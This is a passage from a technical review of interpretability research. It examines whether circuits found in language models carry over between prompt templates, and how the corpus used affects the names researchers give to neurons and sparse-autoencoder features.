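A circuit found on a different prompt kept most of the preference in the first prompt and reversed it in the second. The paper presents this as a warning that adjusting a circuit found on one prompt could have the opposite of the intended effect on another. A single pair of prompts can show that this is possible but not how often it happens. The verb also has to agree with a noun many words earlier in one prompt and with the last word in the other, so the model may well need different computations for them.

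The researchers also tested whether sparse models, trained so that most of their weights are zero, use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser. But on a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, overlap with circuits for a different task rose by a similar amount. The extra overlap may therefore only mean that each part of a sparse model is used for more tasks.

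### Different edges, same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges also do different things. Its main task is copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands and a control set that drew words from all four, and ran each search on three separate sets of prompts. Across five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

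Circuits from different word-frequency bands differed little more than circuits from repeated searches within one band. The average edge overlap was 0.37 between bands and 0.39 within one. The circuits had looked specialised at first, partly because they transferred unevenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of the prompts with more common words right, while circuits from the more common bands got only 72% of the prompts with rarer words right. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which may be why they transferred better.

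The researchers then tested what the band-specific edges did. They started with a strict core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges that appeared in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every set of prompts. If the added edges were specialised, they would help mainly on their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. The figure was 81% in the smallest model and at least 93% in the rest. The researchers call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

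The strict core was not enough by itself, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. A larger core of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The band-specific edges could partly make up for what the strict core lacked, but they added almost nothing to the larger core.

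Redundancy would explain this. Suppose that either edge A or edge B is enough to carry some signal. An algorithm that removes edges one at a time will delete whichever of the two it tests first, because the other still carries the signal. It then has to keep the remaining edge. A circuit with A and a circuit with B do the same job, and a small change in the prompts could decide which edge the algorithm keeps.

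In another experiment, which did not depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. In the three bands where they could match word length, band-specific edges again helped other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own. But rarer words no longer gave larger circuits, and in four of the five models, circuits from more common words transferred better. This supports the idea that circuit size explains the one-way pattern in the copying task. Size can't explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, because they gave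 all their circuits the same share of the edges.

### Could the tests have found a difference?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a positive control to check that its method can detect circuits that are not interchangeable. The researchers trained ten tiny models on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After another, it had to look up one word from the prompt in a table memorised during training and ignore the rest. Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

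Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different parts of the model. In six of the seven models, disabling attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised table, and disabling the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

The usual search and transfer tests then detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an edge overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. The overlap expected from the sizes of the latter circuits alone was 0.14. On average, edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

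Evidence from other kinds of ablation is less clear. The next table shows how much band-specific edges improved accuracy in the copying task on their own band and on the others.

| Parameters | Resampled outputs: own band / others | Zero: own band / others | Mean: own band / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| 410 million | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
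| 1.4 billion | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

With resampled outputs, the edges helped their own band about two points more than the others, a small but statistically significant advantage. The paper attributes this advantage to resampling because it disappeared with zero ablation. That argument is weak for the larger models, because their circuits hardly worked with zero ablation, so no advantage could have shown up. With mean ablation, the advantage in the two larger models in the table was bigger than with resampling, although it was not statistically significant. As the paper points out about the agreement task, a result that is significant with one ablation and not with another does not show that the two results conflict. Wherever the circuits worked, the bands shared most of the benefit, but a small amount of real specialisation remains possible.

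The result also depends on whether researchers test edges or whole components. In the copying task, keeping every outgoing connection of the strict core's components raised accuracy from 0.12–0.62, depending on the model, to 0.51–0.99. A circuit that lacks many necessary edges could therefore pass a transfer test on new prompts if the test keeps whole components, because doing so restores the missing edges.

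The study also covers only one family of models, varies only word frequency and relies mainly on one search algorithm, although a second algorithm found no consistent advantage on the home band either. The search includes or excludes each edge at all positions in the prompt together, so it would miss a difference between two bands that used the same edge at different positions. The tests could also miss advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

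### How much a repeated search changes

The same search can return a different circuit even when the template and word frequency stay the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. An edge's score depends on the prompt and its corrupted version. Researchers want the average score over all such pairs, but a search can only estimate it from the pairs it has.

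Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling their prompts with repeats allowed, and reran the whole circuit search on each. They studied GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters, on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task. They also changed the wording, the replacement values and the way of combining scores. Nearly every kind of change made the circuits unstable. In GPT-2 small, even the exactly computed effects of edges varied widely across individual IOI prompts, so the approximations in fast search algorithms are not the only source of instability.

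Selecting edges by a cutoff makes matters worse. Suppose that 50 edges always score above the cutoff, while another 100 are so close to it that each has an even chance of getting in. A typical circuit has 100 edges. Two independent searches will share the 50 secure edges and about 25 of the borderline ones, and about 125 edges will appear in at least one circuit. Their overlap is therefore

$$\frac{50 + 25}{50 + 75} = 0.60,$$

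although nothing about the model has changed. When Rai and colleagues found circuits on two separate halves of the prompts for one version, the overlap was 0.58. An overlap of 0.5 between versions should be compared with a figure like that one and not with 1. Mouse researchers likewise need to know how much results vary within a laboratory before they can interpret a difference between two laboratories.

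*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* offers a partial remedy. It modifies EAP-IG, a popular algorithm that moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. At each step, the algorithm records the gradient $g_k$, which is how strongly the measured behaviour responds to a small change in an activation $a$. The old and new scores for that activation are

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

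EAP-IG scores an activation by multiplying its average gradient by its total movement. CEAP, the new method, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. Suppose an activation moves by 1, 3 and 1 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its actual effect is 2, and CEAP gives it 2, but EAP-IG gives it $5 \times 2/3$, or about 3.3. A second activation that moves by 3 at each step with a gradient of 1/3 has an effect of 3, and both methods give it 3. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation above the second, even though the second has the larger effect.

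The researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from each dataset and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG's did, or more. But CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, and they still differed between templates.

### Heads recur and neurons do not

Whether two prompts seem to use the same circuit also depends on the size of the circuit's parts. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of the parts each time. For each task, they listed the parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits and measured "reuse", the average share of a single prompt's circuit that was on the list.

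Median reuse was 88.6% when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons. A researcher could use the first figure to argue that a task has one circuit and the second to argue that every prompt has its own.

The high figure is less impressive than it looks, because these circuits are hardly specific to a task. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the other tasks' circuits did. MLP blocks help explain this. In one model they make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, and removing them tends to harm performance on whatever task the model is doing.

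The search algorithm affected the circuit even more than the task did. Circuits that two algorithms found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one algorithm found for two different tasks.

The low figure for neurons doesn't show that the model does something different on every prompt. On most tasks, disabling the few neurons that did recur reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of random ones. The rest of each circuit may consist of neurons that can replace one another, or that matter only because of the prompt's wording. Measuring reuse doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it counts shared parts without testing whether one prompt's neurons would work on another.

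### When the score favours the worse circuit

Transfer tests rely on faithfulness, which can rank the worse of two same-sized circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this without a search algorithm in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They took published circuits and circuits with known mechanisms, and swapped some of their parts for randomly chosen ones. In each pair of altered circuits, they counted one as better if its answers matched the full model's more often on new prompts when resampled outputs replaced everything outside the circuit. Then they checked which of the two a standard faithfulness score ranked higher on other prompts.

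When the score also used resampled outputs, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 4% to 8% of the pairs on four language-model tasks, and choosing that circuit lowered agreement by an average of only 1 to 4 percentage points. With zero ablation on the greater-than task, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance, and the average loss from a wrong choice rose to 26 points. Among circuits found by four search algorithms, the error rate was 13% to 24% even with resampling.

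Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the altered inputs a circuit receives when the rest of the network is ablated. One circuit may perform better than another with the replacement values. To test this, they selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the signals from the intact model, which corrected the ranking in 96 cases. Their standard for the better circuit also depends on resampling, so it is not an independent measure of the true mechanism. But the experiment shows that a visiting circuit could score badly because the replacement values suit it less, and restoring signals is a way to check for this.

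### Telling the explanations apart

When the circuits found on two kinds of prompts differ, the model may be using different mechanisms, the circuits may be interchangeable, or the difference may come from noise or ablation. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Check | Noise or ablation | Interchangeable circuits | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on new prompts of the same kind | If noise, repeats differ as much as the two kinds do | The two kinds may differ more than repeats | The two kinds differ more than repeats |
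| Exchange the circuits | Any loss is no larger than between repeats, or depends on the replacement values | Each works on the other's prompts | Each does clearly worse than the home circuit |
| Change the replacement values, or restore signals from the intact model | If ablation, the loss shrinks or reverses | Both circuits still work | The loss remains |
| Disable each circuit in the full model | No consistent pattern | Both kinds of prompts suffer, or neither does if another route takes over | Mainly its own kind of prompt suffers |

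Repeating the search should come first, because the other results mean little unless we know how much two searches on the same kind of prompt differ. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts then shows whether the two are interchangeable. If both fail, new replacement values can show whether the ablation caused the failure. Disabling each circuit in the full model is a useful final check because it leaves the rest of the network running, as in the positive control with two rules. However, backup heads can hide the damage, so a lack of damage is weak evidence that a circuit is unimportant.

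One-way transfer does not fit any of the explanations by itself. A researcher can take the edges that only the successful circuit has, add them to the failing circuit a few at a time, and see which ones raise the score. Success in both directions can also mislead. As the circuits from mixed tasks showed, one circuit can contain two sets of edges that the model never uses together, and such a circuit would pass a transfer test on both kinds of prompts.

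By these standards, the two-way failures that Rai and colleagues report are good candidates for different mechanisms, but nobody has yet run the last two checks on them. The two groups of templates in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* differ by more than noise, but without a systematic exchange we can't rule out that they are interchangeable. The frequency bands in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are the best-supported case of interchangeable circuits.

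These last two papers tested different things, though their conclusions seem opposed. One changed the grammar of the prompts and mostly compared edges, while the other changed the words but not the arrangement of each prompt, and tested what the circuits could do. The result about word frequency is therefore not a reason to dismiss differences between templates. Rai and colleagues connect the two, because they changed the form of the prompts and also exchanged the circuits. On repeated sequences, the task closest to copying, all nine of their pairs transferred both ways.

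The addition circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Llama was useless for entity binding. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Subramani either, because Rai and colleagues tested which edges are enough for a task, while Li and Subramani tested which components are necessary. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP blocks and still need different connections between those blocks.

The results for EAP-IG conflict more directly. Rai and colleagues used it for their main results, and with 5% of the edges its circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.90 on their home prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in every model except the smallest, EAP-IG circuits the same size as its own circuits got at most 15% of the copying prompts right. Different measures may explain part of the gap. Rai and colleagues compared the scores of right and wrong answers, while the copying test required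 the right word to outscore every other word in the vocabulary. The models and tasks also differed, so settling the question would require scoring the same circuits both ways.

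## Naming neurons and features from one body of text

Even if a circuit passes every transfer test, we learn from it only which components matter for a behaviour. To explain what a component does, researchers often look for features, which are neurons or directions (weighted combinations of neurons) in a network's activations that stand for a concept. They give each feature a name, such as "song titles" or "harmful requests", normally based on a single body of text, or corpus. The choice of corpus can therefore affect the name, just as the choice of templates can affect a circuit.

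### From the strongest examples to a name

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a corpus and record how strongly the feature activates on each passage.
2. Collect the passages that activate it most, often between 10 and 20 of them.
3. Ask a person or a language model what these passages have in common.
4. Use the answer as the feature's name.

The corpus is the feature's environment. A name found in this way describes the examples in the corpus that activated the feature most strongly. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) notes that the corpus may not contain the neuron's concept at all. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which labels features in this way to study how AI agents use tools, therefore treats the labels as aids to the reader rather than definitive names.

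If someone names a feature based on questions from one website and then checks the name only on more text from that website, they make the mistake Wimsatt called locality of testing.

### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered the problem when they tried to confirm some neurons' names on a second corpus. BERT is an older language model that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, each the output of one neuron in its final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

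Anyone who used just one of these corpora could have named the neuron with confidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion", and they tested how common it was. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, another sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top ten for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, some contained the top ten for one of 33 random directions, and 29 contained random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random.

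| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

These samples are small. With 25 neurons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 91%, but even 61% is far above the rate for random sentences, so the top examples do have something in common. This is equally true of random directions, which nobody would expect to represent a concept, so a clear pattern is no evidence that the neuron is special. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

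Each corpus has a top ten for a neuron even if those sentences barely activate it. Neuron 221 may therefore be about songs, with dates only the closest match in Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activations of the top ten sentences for every neuron and every pair of corpora. In 38% of cases the two ranges overlapped, so sentences with unrelated meanings activated the neuron about equally, and weak activation on one corpus doesn't explain the difference in meaning. In the other 62%, one corpus's top ten all activated the neuron more strongly than the other's, so weak activation could explain it.

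### Why almost any direction gives a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each corpus is a narrow sample of language. If we treat each sentence as a point in 768-dimensional space, the four corpora occupy largely separate regions, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus. Second, nearby points tend to be sentences about similar things. Third, annotators see patterns that aren't there.

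A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the first two causes work together. Each row is a cluster of similar sentences, and the neuron's activation is the horizontal position.

| Corpus | Topic | Horizontal | Vertical | Contain a number | Contain a quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Cooking | 1 | 8 | 10% | 10% |
| Questions | Careers | 5 | 9 | 30% | 30% |
| Questions | Song lyrics | 9 | 8 | 50% | 60% |
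| Encyclopedia | Rivers | 1 | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| Encyclopedia | Songs | 5 | 1 | 30% | 20% |
| Encyclopedia | Battles | 9 | 2 | 60% | 20% |

The questions all lie near the top of the space and the encyclopedia sentences near the bottom. The sentences farthest to the right are about song lyrics in one corpus and battles in the other, so the neuron seems to have two meanings. Any other direction also ends at some cluster, such as cooking and rivers on the left, which is why random directions look meaningful too.

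Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept, and the example contains all of them:

- A *global concept* becomes more common along a direction wherever one starts. Numbers do this from left to right in both corpora.
- A *dataset-level concept* becomes more common along a direction only within the region of one corpus. Quotations increase from left to right among the questions but not in the encyclopedia.
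- A *local concept* is a cluster with no direction of its own. Battles are in one place, and moving right from elsewhere does not steadily lead to more of them.

Only "numbers" correctly describes this neuron in both corpora. Someone reading its top sentences would probably name it "song lyrics" or "battles", because the topic is more noticeable and every top sentence shares it.

To look for global concepts in BERT, the researchers sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. A steady trend would occur by chance 1.7% of the time. It occurred for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus and for 1.9% in all four corpora, where most of the trends had the same direction in every corpus. If the corpora were unrelated, we would expect a shared direction in only about 0.06% of pairs.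 BERT therefore has global directions, but most trends that look steady in one corpus do not hold in all four. Many of the words with the widest trends were ordinary ones such as "can" and "is", which a person looking for a topic would ignore.

The evidence that nearby sentences produce the patterns is weaker. For each direction, the researchers measured whether its top sentences were as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. On a scale from 0 to 1, directions with a pattern scored 0.026 and those without one scored 0.010. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are low, so closeness may explain only part of the effect. Unusual sentences also contribute. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

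The annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. In half of the random sets, at least one of the two people saw a pattern.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A name drastically simplifies what a feature does, and milder simplifications can fail in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to predict the right closing bracket in strings of brackets nested up to ten deep, such as "([]){}". The trained models were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets too, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

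The researchers then simplified the lists of numbers that the second layer's attention head compares when it chooses tokens, keeping only the few dimensions that varied most across 1,000 training strings. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it often failed where the original succeeded. Someone who studied the simplified model would have underestimated how well the real one generalizes.

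*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests why. A network may represent an easy property with large differences in its activations and a hard one with small differences, even if it uses both. In one demonstration, keeping only the two dimensions with the most variation preserved an easy property perfectly, but accuracy on a hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four dimensions. If the hard property matters only on unfamiliar inputs, testing on familiar ones can't show that it is missing.

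Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in code-completion models trained on Java. The simplified versions matched the models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one head preserved 75% of the model's correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in another language. There was no visible gap on Java programs with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar input does not always produce one.

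They also tried a simplification that doesn't depend on any corpus, in which the head draws only on its highest-scoring token. It matched the original model except on deeply nested brackets, where it did slightly better. When a second name repeated, the IOI circuit also did better than the model it was meant to describe.

Friedman and colleagues point to a parallel in neuroscience, where early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids as stimuli. When researchers later used more natural scenes, they discovered neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, a kind of motion that a single bar on a plain screen can't produce.

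### The text that produces the features

Many researchers now name features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a long list. It learns this list from a corpus, so the choice of text can affect which features it finds as well as what researchers name them.

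*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* demonstrates this with a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the model's activations. They used the Pile, a large and varied collection of texts, for one and a million conversations with chatbots for the other. Each autoencoder captured about 81% of the variation in activations on its own kind of text and about 75% on the other kind.

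The difference was much larger for refusing harmful requests. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The researchers tried to rebuild this direction from each autoencoder's features. A single feature from the chat autoencoder rebuilt it better than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent references to harm in general, and often activated on words such as "bomb". The researchers suggest that requests for harmful help are rare in the Pile, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features gains little by using one for them.

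They trained only one autoencoder per combination of model and corpus, and chance also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that large autoencoders trained on identical data from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe much higher agreement between a pair of smaller autoencoders, with 94% of one's features having a close match in the other. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the refusal result, because the result recurred with a second pair of autoencoders, which learned from the model before its chat training. The one in this pair that used conversations rebuilt the refusal direction better than an autoencoder that learned from the chat model using the Pile.

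Training an autoencoder on the right text doesn't guarantee that its features will work on other inputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred inconsistently to other subjects. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which studied images, explains more generally that autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct activations accurately, which doesn't determine how their features behave on unfamiliar inputs.

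### Do the descriptions hold on new passages?

Researchers now usually test a description by giving it to a language model and asking which new passages will activate the feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) finds that several common tests fail basic sanity checks, including tests that use only strongly activating inputs. With only those inputs, a test can't catch a description that is too broad, because "English text" would fit every passage.

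A description is also too broad if many passages fit it but don't activate the feature, and this is harder to detect. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They tested features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B.

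Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, almost the same as the 83% for passages that did activate it, so the quality of the new passages doesn't explain the failures. The failure rate may be higher for features in general, because Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the autoencoder's features, mostly because they were rare or needed a longer passage to activate.

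One cause is that autoencoders are trained to use as few features at a time as possible. Shi and colleagues describe a feature for words beginning with S that does not activate on "short", because a separate feature for the word "short" activates instead. Disabling that second feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The name "words beginning with S" fits all the strongest examples, none of which would reveal the exception.

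Descriptions also depend on where the examples come from. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) generated artificial passages to activate 512 autoencoder features. For 31% of the features, the best of eight artificial passages activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten million tokens. But descriptions based on artificial passages covered only 38% of the real passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for the paper's corpus baseline.

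Examples can be too artificial to be useful for naming a neuron. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, searched for the inputs that would most activate each of 924 BERT neurons, without requiring them to be real words. The resulting inputs resembled no word in BERT's vocabulary and activated the neurons more than 30 times as strongly as the best single word did. A top example from a corpus may therefore use only a small part of a neuron's range. But a name has to describe what the neuron does with text, and BERT never receives these inputs in ordinary use. A biologist would likewise learn little about a cat's coat from temperatures at which no cat can live.

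Other results are more encouraging. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that seems to indicate unsupported statements. The researchers named it using a dataset about such errors, then found that its top examples in a corpus of chatbot conversations fitted the same description. Neuron 221 failed this check. However, the researchers did not quantify this match. They had a language model predict the feature's activation on 24 new passages, and the predictions correlated reasonably well with the real values (0.67), but those passages came from the original dataset.

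### How much broad corpora and causal tests help

One could naturally reply to Bolukbasi and colleagues that researchers shouldn't name a feature from Quora questions alone. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, make this argument for their own work. They studied neurons that promote a particular next word and described when certain attention heads activate them. Their 10,000 prompts came from the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing. The 20 strongest prompts for each neuron came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and most often from four. A pattern found across several kinds of text is less likely to be peculiar to one of them.

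Neo and colleagues also switched off the heads one at a time. This lowered the probability of the predicted word more on prompts where the head had been active than on other prompts, which is evidence that the heads help to predict it. The effect was small, possibly because other heads took over. The descriptions were also not very accurate. For heads in GPT-2 Large, a language model given a head's description scored about 0.575 on average when predicting whether the head would be active, and guessing would score about 0.5. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest examples all came from one kind of text.

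A broad corpus reduces the problem but does not remove it. It can still contain too little of the relevant text, as the Pile did with harmful requests. When researchers combine several sources into one list of top examples, the source with the strongest activations can also fill the list. Neuron 221 might then get a single name, even though separate lists for each source would have revealed several meanings.

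Causal tests can show that the model uses a feature, but the feature's name may still be wrong. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared what activates autoencoder features with what the features make the model more likely to write. The two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features analysed, though in most of these cases they were sensibly connected. For example, one feature responds to text about tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. A researcher who saw only the effect would have named it differently.

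Causal tests don't always distinguish trained features from random ones either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at or kept near random values. In one version, the directions that rebuild the activations had to stay near their random starting points. A language model used descriptions of the features to sort passages into activating and non-activating ones, and was right 88% of the time for this version and 90% for normal autoencoders. This version also did as well as a normal autoencoder on a causal test, which involved editing facts in the model being studied.

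This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the part of the autoencoder that decides when each feature activates could still learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed that part at random values instead, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that were right more than 70% of the time. Random features did much worse here than in BERT, perhaps because predicting new activations is harder than noticing a pattern in ten sentences. Shi and colleagues also cite a causal test on the IOI task in which autoencoders with random rebuilding directions did much worse than normal ones. Some causal tests can detect what training adds, and researchers should check whether theirs can by also running it on randomized autoencoders.

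Makelov and colleagues describe a separate illusion, in which copying activations along a direction changes the model's answer by switching on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A broader corpus would therefore not fix it.

### Naming on one corpus and predicting on another

A researcher can test a name directly by using it to predict activations in a different kind of text:

1. Choose two corpora that differ in style and subject, such as encyclopedia articles and conversations, before looking at any examples.
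2. Name the feature from the first corpus, using passages with strong, weak and no activation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples documents in this way.
3. Give only the name to a language model or a person, and have them predict which passages will activate the feature. Use new passages from the first corpus, then passages from the second.
4. Keep the same cutoff for "active" in both corpora. Otherwise, weak activations could count as the second corpus's strongest examples.
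5. Repeat all of this for a set of random directions, with cutoffs that make them active about as often as the feature.

Suppose that half the test passages are active, so that guessing is right 50% of the time, and the predictions have these accuracies:

| Test passages | Feature A | Feature B | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corpus | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| Second corpus | 84% | 61% | 60% |

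On the first corpus, the names for features A and B seem to fit equally well, and neither fits much better than the names for random directions. On the second corpus, A's name still fits, but B's fits hardly better than a name for a random direction.

B may still represent something. The researcher can name it again from the second corpus and test that name on the first. If the new name works on both, the original name was just too narrow, like "song lyrics" for a neuron that responds to numbers. If neither name works on the other corpus, the researcher can look for a broader description that covers both sets of examples and test it on a third corpus. If there is no such description, the researcher can accurately report only that B has a known meaning in one kind of text. If B is almost never active in the second corpus, there is too little evidence to say what it means there, and the researcher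 needs a different corpus.
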